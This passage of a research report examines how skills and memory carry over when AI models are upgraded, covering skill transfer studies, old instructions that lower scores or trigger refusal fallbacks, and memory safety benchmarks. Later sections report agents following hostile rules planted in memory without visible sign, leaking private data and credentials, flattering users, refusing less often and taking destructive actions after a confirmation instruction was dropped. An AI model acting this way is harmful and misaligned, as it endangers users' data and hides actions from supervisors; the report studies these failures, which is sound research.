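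The weaker model's role is clearer in *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 35 billion and 122 billion weights, each revised Anthropic's published spreadsheet skill without help from a stronger model. Each model attempted 200 practice tasks, analysed its results and edited the skill, and could compare its failures with the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of 200 new spreadsheet tasks that each model completed.

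| Skill in use | 35B reader | 122B reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.0% | 27.7% |
| Anthropic's original | 9.7% | 48.3% |
| Revised by the 35B model | 29.7% | 55.0% |
| Revised by the 122B model | 30.8% | 69.8% |

The smaller model's revision of the skill raised the larger model's score by 6.7 points over the original skill. The larger model's own revision raised it by 21.5 points, so the smaller model's revision provided less than a third of that gain.

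The size of the gap depends on how the models revise the skill. The revisions above used both successes and failures. When each model revised the skill from its failures alone, the larger model scored 65.0% with the smaller model's version and 65.8% with its own. GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, also benefited when Ni and colleagues gave it skills from both Qwen models.

In the best of many comparisons, a skill from the smaller model raised the larger model's score on WikiTableQuestions, a test of questions about tables, by 57.65 points to 81.4%. But that gain was measured against a poor skill that the larger model had drafted without practice. With Anthropic's original skill, the larger model scored 74.7%, about 7 points lower. The smaller model's skill also lowered the larger model's score on one of the spreadsheet measures by 7.7 points.

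*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to a weaker model learning without help. Coding agents wrote the memories from their own attempts at problems, and a language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so the agents had no verified solutions to copy. The memories also came from different benchmarks than the one being tested. GPT-5-mini solved 51.5% of problems with no memory, 51.8% with memories from DeepSeek V3.2 and 52.8% with memories from Qwen3-Coder, both of which were weaker than GPT-5-mini on these tests. With its own memories, it solved 54.3%.

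GPT-5-mini's memories also helped the weaker models, raising DeepSeek's score by 1.5 points and Qwen3-Coder's by 1.1. Kim and colleagues give no error margins, and several of these differences are too small to mean much. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, both weaker models' memories slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's score. The safest reading is that the stronger model gained little or nothing on unfamiliar work from a weaker model's general coding advice.

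A stronger model doesn't always do best with skills optimised on itself. In *GraphSkillEvo* (2026), skills optimised with the much weaker GPT-5.4-nano helped GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 scored 71.8 with the skill optimised with nano and 69.4 with one optimised directly on GPT-5.4. It scored only 53.2 with a skill that an older method, SkillOpt, had produced with nano, so the method used to produce a skill can matter more than the model used.

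A model usually does better with its own skills than with another model's, and a difference in strength doesn't explain this advantage. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 30% without skills, but GPT-5.2 reached 69.8% with its own skills and 65.0% with skills from Opus.

Other studies of skill transfer moved skills only from stronger models to weaker ones, so they can't show how much a stronger model gains from a weaker model's skills. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) transferred skills from GPT-5.4 to its mini and nano versions, *SkillAdam* (2026) from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4-mini, and *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) from Claude Opus 4.6 to four weaker models. In two of these studies, the skills also didn't come from the source model alone, because *SkillOpt* has a separate frontier model write the edits and *OPENSKILL* collects material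 from documentation and the web.

### What can a stronger model learn from a weaker one?

The most convincing explanation is that the weaker model's notes contain local knowledge. A bank's procedures are partly arbitrary, so general ability isn't enough for a model to work out which of two reasonable actions this bank requires. Sonnet could search the same policy documents with or without memory, but Mistral's notes helped because they connected a situation to the action that the bank counted as correct. In the ferry company's code, the note about the local database would help model B for the same reason, however good B was at programming.

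A weaker model might also have solved problems that the stronger one missed. Tablan and colleagues give this as a reason for Sonnet's gain, but their data don't support it well. Without memory, Mistral solved 13 tasks at least once, and Sonnet solved all 13 too. Mistral had something to add on seven tasks, but only after it began to receive corrections.

Mistral was more reliable than Sonnet on a few tasks. Without memory, Mistral solved two of them in all four attempts, while Sonnet solved one once and the other twice. With Mistral's notes, Sonnet solved each twice. That is one extra success in eight attempts, so the notes seem to have helped Sonnet only a little. Models with more distinct strengths might gain more from each other's notes, but this experiment gives only weak evidence of that.

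A stronger model may also gain good working habits, since it may know what to do but not do it consistently. The checklist in Recuris reminds an agent to do what it has promised. The skill that the larger Qwen model wrote includes an instruction to recalculate formulas and read them back after changing a spreadsheet. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the cases in which a memory turned a coding failure into a success. Most of the benefit came from routines such as inspecting code before editing it, or writing a quick test when no official one was available, while particular algorithms accounted for only 5.5%.

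Working code should be the easiest thing to inherit, because a script gives the same output no matter which model wrote or runs it. But none of these studies tests this, since none measures the value of scripts separately from written instructions.

The closest evidence is mixed and comes from GPT-5-mini using its own memories from other benchmarks. It gained 3.7 points from general advice but only 1.1 from records of past commands and their results. In one case it followed an old record too closely and hit an error. Code is likely to be more useful when the new task is in the same project as the old one, as it normally is after an upgrade.

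### Does the stronger model gain more than the weaker one did?

A vendor may know how much a skill library helped its old model and hope to use that to predict how much it will help the new one. To test whether this works, a study has to give both models the same finished library and compare each model's score with the library to its own score without it.

Tablan and colleagues didn't test either model with its own finished store. Mistral solved 23 of the 97 tasks (23.7%) in its fourth attempt, when its store was nearly finished. That was about 17 points above its average without memory, while Sonnet gained 6.6 points from Mistral's finished store. Mistral therefore seems to have gained more from its notes than Sonnet did, but the conditions weren't the same.

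Recuris gives a cleaner comparison. On the shop tasks, Opus 5 gained 15.6 points and Doubao, the weaker model, gained 23.3 from the same package. Doubao gained more because it had more failures to begin with, and the package removed about 56% of each model's failures. The comparison still isn't exact, because each model also played the customer in its own tests, and Opus may have been an easier or harder customer than Doubao.

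In *Trace2Skill*, which model gained more depended on the starting skill. When the smaller Qwen model revised Anthropic's skill, it gained 20.0 points and the larger model gained 6.7. When it started from a model's own draft, it gained 4.3 points and the larger model gained 8.3. In the coding study, DeepSeek gained more than GPT-5-mini from DeepSeek's memories, while Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5-mini gained about equally from Qwen3-Coder's memories.

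These gains follow no consistent pattern, so the old model's gain is a poor guide to the new model's and isn't a safe upper limit on it. A model can also gain less and still finish with a higher score. For example, with the Recuris package, Opus completed 87.9% of the shop tasks and Doubao 81.4%. Claims about what a deployed model can't do should be based on its final score.

### When is a cold-start score too low?

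A cold-start score is about right when the stored material adds little, as was roughly the case for Opus on the airline tasks. It is likely to be too low when the model still fails often and the product keeps records of how similar jobs were eventually solved, as in customer service or long-term work on one company's software. The risk of underestimating is greater if people or automatic checks have corrected the old model's mistakes, because the new model then inherits knowledge from those corrections as well as from the old model.

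This benefit also depends on how the harness presents the skills. In one version of Recuris, the harness showed Doubao the relevant skill just before the model changed the database, and Doubao completed 83.6% of the shop tasks. In another, the harness showed all ten of the same skills on every turn and let Doubao decide when to use them, and it completed 65.6%. A test that includes a customer's skill library but presents it differently from the real product could still underestimate the model.

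Skills in a short text file can make more difference to performance than the gap between two sizes of model. In Microsoft's summary of its *SkillOpt* research, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 64.3 across six benchmarks with optimised skills, while the larger GPT-5.4 averaged 59.7 without skills. A frontier model wrote the skills for GPT-5.4-mini, so this comparison doesn't test inheritance.

Claims that a model can't do a task are especially easy to get wrong because they rest on failures. Sonnet failed one of the banking tasks in all four attempts without memory and in all four while building its own memory store. After eight failures, a tester could reasonably have concluded that Sonnet couldn't do the task. With Mistral's notes, it succeeded in two of four attempts.

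These studies tested models on ordinary customer service, office work, mathematics and programming. None measured whether a weaker model's notes would help a stronger one with dangerous tasks. The banking results suggest that any benefit would depend heavily on whether the notes contained a verified solution.

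## When do old instructions and skills make a new model worse?

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for the new model and can lower the quality of its output. The guide recommends reviewing older instructions and removing them if the model does better without them. It gives no figures for how often old skills lower quality or by how much.

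In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that the models didn't need most of the text for tasks of that kind, but it isn't evidence that the text made them worse. Anthropic doesn't report higher scores after the cut, and if scores stayed about the same, the old prompt can't have done much harm on those tasks.

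Anthropic also moved some of the text instead of removing it, putting the instructions on code review and verification into separate skills that Claude Code opens when needed. The original prompt also included strong rules against rare disasters, such as deleting files, and ordinary coding evaluations may hardly test for such disasters.

Anthropic can update the system prompt on the day it releases a model, but instruction files and skills belong to users, who may not look at them for months.

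### How old text gets in the way

An instruction can stop a model from using a better solution that it would have found on its own. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, traced one such case in a test of public web-development skills. Claude Sonnet 4 had to add a window titled "Create Blog" to a small website. It first put the same words in the heading and on the button, and the automatic check failed because it found two matches. Without a skill, Sonnet used its one remaining attempt to rename the button "Submit", passed, and reached task 11 of 20.

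With a skill for React, a web framework, Sonnet renamed the button "Create Blog Post", in line with the skill's rule that a button should restate its action. The new label still contained "Create Blog", so the check failed again and the run ended at task 4. The rule is sensible web design, but Sonnet would have recovered from its mistake without it. The loss came from only one of three runs.

Old instructions can also contradict newer ones. In transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the skills and the user's request had each contributed instructions. Anthropic says Claude can usually work out what the user wants but has to think harder about it, so the main effect is probably a delay. An upgrade can create new conflicts. Under Claude Code's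 new system prompt, the model should match the commenting style of the surrounding code, but a project's old instruction file may still forbid comments.

Examples can narrow the range of solutions a model considers. Anthropic used to recommend examples of how to use each tool, but now finds that they constrain its newest models. Yang and Fan removed the example code from skills in five cases where the whole skill had helped on average. Without the examples, Sonnet 4 scored 15.3 points higher, DeepSeek V4 Flash 8.3 points lower, Qwen3-Coder-30B 3.7 points lower, and GPT-5.1 about the same. Yang and Fan consider Sonnet 4 the strongest of the four, which would fit Anthropic's advice, but five cases are too few to establish a pattern.

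Sometimes a skill makes a model worse just by adding length. Yang and Fan also replaced each skill with an irrelevant one of about the same length. The relevant skills lowered Sonnet's score by 4.2 points and the irrelevant ones lowered it by 3.3, so most of the loss had little to do with the advice. The relevant skills lowered GPT-5.1's score by 1.3 points and the irrelevant ones by only 0.2, which suggests that the content was responsible.

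Other instructions stop working. Fable 5.1 usually follows a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Fable 5.2 keeps thinking at medium effort and above. Its thinking counts towards the output limit, so the model may reach a tight limit before it writes any answer. A test would probably mark that as a failure, although the model might have answered correctly with a higher limit.

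### When the test scores a different model

An old instruction can also trigger a safeguard that the previous model didn't have. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, automated checks that can decline a request. One of them looks for attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a model of its own. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens after a refusal. With an old skill in place, a test could go wrong like this:

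1. A team has a skill from an earlier model that includes an instruction to write out all its thinking before answering. This was once a common way to get better answers.
2. The team switches to Fable 5, and the harness loads the skill for a test task. A classifier flags the instruction, and Fable 5 refuses.
3. The team has named Opus 4.8 as a fallback model. Anthropic's servers run the same request on Opus 4.8 and return its answer.
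4. The test program grades that answer and records it as Fable 5's.

The response includes the name of the model that answered, so a tester who checks it can catch the mistake. But for about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to Opus 4.8 without the usual marker of a switch. One line in a skill could therefore cause Opus 4.8 to do most of a long task meant to test Fable 5. Testers can also set up this fallback deliberately, as shown in the documentation for Inspect, an evaluation tool maintained by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

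Anthropic has since changed how it handles this kind of refusal. The later version of *Refusals and fallback* lists no recommended fallback for requests to reproduce reasoning. It advises developers to change the prompt instead, and warns that the wording that triggers the refusal may be in a skill. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic's servers don't retry these requests on another model. The test would then record a refusal, which still understates what the model can do but doesn't credit it with another model's answer.

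Other refusals still lead to a switch to another model. In Claude's own apps, Opus 5 and 5.5 may hand requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory and files, so "a fallback can be triggered by content you didn't type", according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. For example, a security company's stored notes on penetration testing might cause a switch during an unrelated job.

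Evaluators have already had to deal with results that mixed two models' work, though the test questions caused the mixing, not old skills. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. A separate log recorded the switch, but the response did not. The evaluators therefore reported results separately for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and tasks where Opus 4.8 contributed.

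### Has the model outgrown the skill?

Whether a skill becomes unnecessary depends on what it is for. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* distinguishes two kinds. Some skills help the model do something it can't do reliably by itself, such as placing text correctly on a PDF form that has no fields. Others record how a particular team wants the model to carry out steps it can already do, as in a checklist for reviewing confidentiality agreements.

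A better model may make the first kind redundant but can't do the same to the second, which records local knowledge, such as how the ferry company publishes its website. That skill goes out of date when the company changes its process.

It isn't always obvious which kind an instruction is. "Run all tests after every change" looks like a preference, but Ines added it because model A kept skipping tests. If model B runs them without being told, the instruction is no longer needed.

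Anthropic suggests running the same tests with and without a skill. If the model passes without it, the model may have outgrown it. Anthropic's tool for writing skills can run both versions and have another agent compare the results without knowing which is which. Suppose Ines has a skill for filling in the port authority's forms and tries it on ten forms. She could get any of these results:

| Correct without the skill | Correct with it | Likely explanation | What to do |
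| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9 | The skill adds ability | Keep it |
| 9 | 9 | The model has outgrown it | Remove it |
| 9 | 5 | The skill gets in the way | Remove or rewrite it |
| 1 | 1 | Neither the model nor the skill is good enough | Repair it |

A skill's gain is the score with the skill minus the score without it. The gain is zero in both the second and fourth rows, so Ines could easily confuse them if she looks only at that number. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, tested how much this matters for a published rule that removes a skill when its gain is within 0.10 of zero. They generated tasks from a large public collection of skills and ran them on Qwen3.6-27B. The rule removed 57.5% of the skills in the fourth row's situation, as if the model no longer needed them.

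Wang and colleagues recommend removing a skill only if the model scores at least 0.8 without it and some other model benefits from the skill on the same task. Otherwise the task may be too easy to show whether the model has the ability. Nearly half of the high scores came from tasks where no other model benefited.

Even then, one task isn't enough to decide whether to remove a skill. When Wang and colleagues used one task to decide and another to check, their rule still removed 14% of the skills described in the fourth row, compared with 45% for the rule based on gain. The results also differed between models, so a team would need to repeat the test after each upgrade.

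### One skill library, four models

*Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence that the same skills can help one model and harm another. The researchers, a different group from the one behind Recuris, gave the same skill library to four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. They also developed MASA, a method that rewrites a library for a particular model.

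The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it away. For the "one rewrite" column, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted the library once, using a description of the model that would read it.

| Model | No skills | Shared library | One rewrite | MASA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
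| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 20.0% | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 25.0% | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 42.1% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 65.7% |

The shared library helped three models but lowered the 8B model's score by 7.1 percentage points. There were 140 tasks, so the 8B model completed ten fewer with the library and the others completed four to seven more. Differences that small could be partly chance. But Yu and colleagues also wrote shorter and longer versions of the library, and all three versions lowered the 8B model's score.

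The loss was much larger than average on the simplest chores, which involve picking up one object and putting it somewhere. The 8B model's success rate on these fell from 54.3% to 17.1% with the skill library. The library helped on heating and cleaning tasks, where the model had done badly without skills. Without skills, the model often took a short, direct route to the goal, but with them it explored or deliberated more than it needed to.

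Yang and Fan similarly found that their skills lowered scores on easy tasks by 4.0 to 10.7 points for all four of their models, but did not consistently lower scores on harder tasks. If this holds more widely, old skills may be more likely to lower scores after an upgrade, because more tasks are easy for a stronger model.

Stronger models sometimes do better with longer instructions. The 14B and 32B Qwen models did best with the most detailed version of the library, as did the largest of three Gemma models from Google. Anthropic's advice may still hold for Fable 5, because these models failed most of the tasks and so had more use for detailed help than Fable 5 would. They also differ in size rather than release date, so comparing them only roughly approximates an upgrade.

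A skill's record under the old model may be a poor guide to whether to keep it for the new one. Yang and Fan tested 117 pairings of 31 skills with 50 projects, running each pairing three times on each of four models. A skill's effect on one model was almost useless for predicting its effect on another, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.12. On one project, a database skill raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 67% and lowered DeepSeek's from 42% to 20%. With only three runs per pairing, random error pushes the correlations towards zero, so the true relationship is probably somewhat stronger. Two successive models from one company may also be more alike than these four.

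### What can a clean-up recover?

The 8B model scored 32.1% without skills, 25.0% with the shared library, and 57.9% with skills adapted by MASA. In MASA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites the skills based on the model's failures, the model tries the new versions on practice tasks, and the best-scoring versions become the basis for further rewrites. MASA revises the general advice first, then the advice for each type of task separately.

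The trials seem to matter most. A single rewrite by the same DeepSeek model, without trials, left the 8B model at 27.1%, still below its score with no skills. Some of MASA's gain must also come from what the stronger model learned during practice, not just from a better fit between skill and model.

Still, the rewritten skills show why a skill should suit the model that uses it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, all four models had trouble choosing a product in the right colour, but for different reasons. The 4B model tended to settle for a similar colour, so its new skill required it to match exactly or leave. The 8B model gave up on products too easily, so its new skill required it to accept an approximate match. Giving the 4B model's rule to the 8B model would probably have made its main fault worse. An instruction file full of corrections for one model could likewise worsen the faults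 of its successor.

The benefit of rewriting varied a lot between tests. In WebShop, the 14B model completed 2.8% of purchases without skills, 1.6% with the shared library and 29.2% with MASA's rewritten version. On question answering with web search, the shared library already helped all four models, and rewriting added at most 2.8 points.

MASA can need thousands of trial runs, so a busy team may prefer to ask the new model to tidy up the old skills. That can make the skills worse if the model has no results to learn from. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), six models repeatedly rewrote expert-written skills using only their own judgement. On tasks with several steps, scores fell by an average of 10.9 points after five rounds and 14.6 after thirty. On a test of medical calculations, thirty rounds lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% that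 the models achieved without a skill. A single rewrite after an upgrade should do less damage, but the skills lost value fastest in the early rounds. Anthropic says that Fable 5 is good at updating skills during a task, when it can see what works.

Routine maintenance is safer but appears to help less. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that merges duplicate skills, retires little-used ones that have a duplicate, repairs those that often fail, and adds checks on their output. The program follows fixed rules and makes almost no calls to a language model. When seven existing agents planned ALFWorld chores with a library of 200 skills, maintaining the library raised their success rates by between 0 and 2.9 percentage points.

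Maintenance helped more in an agent that Song and colleagues designed around it, which scored 79.5% with maintenance and 71.9% without. In that test, the agents received the correct details for each task, such as which object to use, which real users wouldn't always supply. The experiments all used GPT-4o-mini, so they measure only the benefit of repairing a deteriorated skill library. The maintenance program also doesn't check whether a skill suits the model that uses it.

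### Many old prompts keep working

A team should still start from its old files at each upgrade. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* recommends first running the new model with the old prompt and settings, comparing it with the old model, and changing the prompt only to fix a measured failure. A complete rewrite makes it hard to tell what caused a new problem.

The size of the upgrade also matters. Anthropic advises reviewing old skills when moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, a large step. For the smaller step to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says Fable 5 prompts should perform well without changes. Anthropic calls the move to Fable 5.2 "mostly drop-in", but its checklist still includes a review of old prompts and skills.

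Some old instructions may become more useful. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* says that Fable 5 can apply a user's preferences and skills throughout a task that lasts for days, while earlier models might have lost track of them. That would mainly help with skills that record a preference.

These are vendors' recommendations, not measurements, and experiments show that corrections for an old model's mistakes can also help a new one. The Recuris package raised Opus 5's score on shop tasks even though it was built from a weaker model's failures. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), Opus 4.8 did better on five of six measures with a library from the weaker Sonnet than with its own, probably because Sonnet made more basic mistakes and so wrote stricter rules, which also helped Opus.

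A skill based on a weak model's attempts can also be harmful. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) compared two spreadsheet skills, both written by GPT-5.4-mini. The one based on a weak model's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points, while the one based on GPT-5.4's own attempts helped all six models that used it. Old text probably does little harm in most cases and serious harm in a few, and a team can't reliably identify the harmful cases without testing.

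### Why a test on inherited state can be too low

A test that uses only the inherited files, as the old model left them, measures how the new model performs on the first day after the upgrade. Users may soon change the files. Claude Code's /doctor command helps them trim skills and instruction files, so Ines could clean up hers in an afternoon. The new model might then perform better than it did in the test.

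Testing a new model without the old files can still underestimate it. Qwen3-8B scored far lower with the shared skill library removed than with rewritten skills. Rewriting skills can also remove the wording that caused a refusal, so the new model answers a request it declined in testing.

A score that is too low makes a claim that the new model can't do a task look stronger than it is, so the tester also needs to test the model with instructions improved for it. Few customers would run a search as long as MASA's, but the claim has to hold for those who do.

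## Can inherited memory carry unsafe behaviour into a new model?

Inherited memory can probably carry unsafe behaviour into a new model, although the most direct test is missing. That test would give a model's successor the memory store that the model built in ordinary use, then measure safety. Goyal and Ray recommend testing a new model on the old store, but their own experiment measured only recall. The four main studies of memory safety either give many models the same memories or let each agent build its own, so none of them gives a successor the store its predecessor built.

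Memory can lead to unsafe behaviour in three ways. True and harmless memories can change how a model acts, such as by making it flatter the user or repeat a private fact in the wrong setting. The memory store can also contain a mistaken lesson or an expired permission, like the ferry company's note to disregard the refund test. Finally, a hostile outsider may plant an instruction in memory during one session that takes effect in another.

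### More memory, more violations

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens as harmless memories accumulate. It tested e-mail assistants on two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, and on real mailboxes from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Each simulated office had about 4,000 messages, none of them hostile. In a typical failure, a diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant's search brings up notes on a different diabetic patient, and the reply includes that person's details.

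Counting failures over time wouldn't show that memory caused them. In one Enron mailbox, violations rose for an assistant with memory but also for one without, because the e-mails themselves became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore kept the test requests fixed and varied only the memory:

1. They replay the first 200 messages so that the assistant builds up a memory, then freeze it.
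2. They give the assistant 40 fixed requests and save none of them.
3. They give the same model the same requests with an empty memory.
4. They blame memory for a violation only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the matching answer without it is safe, and they can match the unsafe content to something the search retrieved.
5. They start again with the first 400 messages, then 600, and so on.

In tests of eight memory designs, violations usually rose as memory grew. With designs that search widely through the past, memory caused violations on roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the simulated offices. With a design that favours recent messages, the rate stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower but also rose. The rise mostly remained when the messages were shuffled, so the amount stored seems to matter more than the order.

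Designs that retrieve summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieve the original wording. In one case, a summary combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which no e-mail supported.

These percentages overstate the everyday risk because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests on which at least one design had failed in a pilot. A random set of requests showed the same rise at lower levels. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, was also too strict. A person checked 855 pairs of answers and agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory.

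A larger memory store may well lead the judge to make more of these errors, although Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the errors don't depend on how much the assistant has stored and so can't explain the rise. The judge wrongly flagged 112 safe answers with memory and 35 without. In one case, it reported a leak of another patient's data that was in the retrieved notes but not in the answer. The human labels still support the main finding, since the person found 177 of the 855 answers unsafe with memory and 83 without.

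Another experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two agents that work on a user's computer and keep their memories in plain text files. The testers planted fake credentials and gave the agents 20 routine developer tasks, each involving a saved note about how the agent had done the job before. They counted a violation when a fake credential appeared in the agent's output, files or logs, so no judge was needed. They then added up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated, harmless developer work to the memory.

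Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and harness. They rose fastest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and slowest for Claude Opus 4.6, so a stronger model may resist better. But the harness can matter a great deal too, since GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% (two tasks) on OpenClaw and reached 30% (six tasks) on SecLaw. No agent pointed out the problem. The notes recorded the agent's own earlier work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would follow its predecessor's notes as readily.

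A record of successful work can also make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories of harmless tasks only. The share of harmful web requests that each model carried out then rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. When they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 17% and 38%, so the added length didn't cause the increase.

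They explain this by saying that such memories record how to finish a task but rarely when to refuse one. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) had earlier found that a coding agent's refusal rate fell by 45% as the agent accumulated experience. Each model in the seven-model study used its own experience, but a new model would inherit the same kind of record, because agents mostly save what worked.

### Flattery and misplaced private facts

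*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the same 500 cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories about a user. In 200 cases the model should keep an irrelevant memory out of its answer, and in another 200 it should answer objectively despite a stored belief or trait. The other 100 test whether the model still uses memories when they help. A judge model scores the answers. In the first two groups, which test safety, a model fails a case if any of its three answers is bad.

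The median model used irrelevant memories in its answers in 53% of cases and deferred to the user's beliefs in nearly 98%. Leakage was worst when memories about education affected answers to questions about health. These rates are high partly because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made other models fail. But memory causes much of the problem. Giving each question a different user's memories cut leakage to between a half and a twelfth of its original level, and removing the memories substantially reduced the deference.

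Inspect Evals has a ready-to-run version of *PersistBench*, with new results from February 2026 for two of the models. Five of the six new figures fall within the original margins of error.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew because it flattered users. The update reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. The results of the usual tests and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update anyway.

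OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and a change meant to make better use of memory. OpenAI also said that user memory sometimes made flattery worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The episode shows that a new version was used with users' existing memories, but not that those memories caused the problem. OpenAI fixed it by restoring the earlier model and mentions no change to users' memories, so the main cause was evidently the new model.

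### Mistaken lessons and expired permissions

Some stored advice is wrong, or was right only once. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 108 question cases, on subjects such as health, money and privacy, and 83 cases in which an agent carries out a task with tools. Each case mixes correct and misleading memories. In one of the question cases, a user accepted an app's privacy policy when signing up. The assistant treats that as lasting consent and says there is no need to read the updated version.

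Every case has three rounds, and the model's answer goes into memory after each one. In some runs, a simulated user praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution. Across nine models, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 76% in the first round to 80% in the third without this feedback, and from 75% to 88% with it.

Xie and colleagues also ran some models without any memory. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in the first round.

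| Model | Questions: no memory | Questions: with memory | Tasks: no memory | Tasks: with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 85.2 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3 | 67.0 | not reported | 74.7 |

The misleading memories made the models much less safe on the questions but did no visible harm on the tasks, where the two Qwen models were just as unsafe without them. Without the empty-memory run, a reader would have blamed memory for the unsafe behaviour on both. Gemini was the safest of the three on the questions, but memory raised its unsafe rate by about 40 points, as much as for the weaker models. Its rate with memory was therefore lower because it started lower, not because the memories affected it less.

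A memory store can also become unsafe by losing an instruction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents in which a harness shortened a long context and dropped an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agents then took destructive actions that the user had ruled out. A summary that an old model leaves for its successor could omit such an instruction too.

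### Hostile text that acts later

In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether malicious instructions in outside material can affect an agent's later work. After checking whether the agent had saved the instruction as a rule, they removed the original material and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. They ran the benchmark's 288 cases three times on each of four combinations of agent and model. The table shows how often the agent followed a rule from outside material after saving it.

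| Agent | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Code | 62.5% | 59.4% |

Changing the model made a difference of one to three points, compared with 12 to 17 for changing the agent. In about 56% of these cases, the agent followed the rule, completed the task and showed no sign of anything unusual, so a supervisor who checked only that the work was done would have missed it.

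These figures include only cases in which the agent saved the rule, so they aren't overall success rates for an attacker. Each combination also built its own memory, so the models weren't reading identical text. Because the agents kept some other files between sessions, Wang and colleagues don't attribute the results to memory alone.

The saved rules often persisted through later work. In a separate test with Claude Code, the rate fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini after four unrelated work sessions. A rule saved shortly before an upgrade could therefore still be active after it. The new model might be better at detecting hostile instructions on web pages, but it may be less likely to flag one stored in its own memory.

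### Do newer models resist the same memories better?

*PersistBench* offers the best comparison because it gives every model the same text. The table shows failure rates for some of the 18 models. The newer model is second in the GPT, Llama and Grok pairs. The models in each Claude and Gemini pair differ mainly in size, and the larger one is second.

| Model | Irrelevant memory in answer | Defers to user's beliefs | Fails to use helpful memory |
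| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.0% | 96.0% | 59.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.5% | 99.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 83.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |

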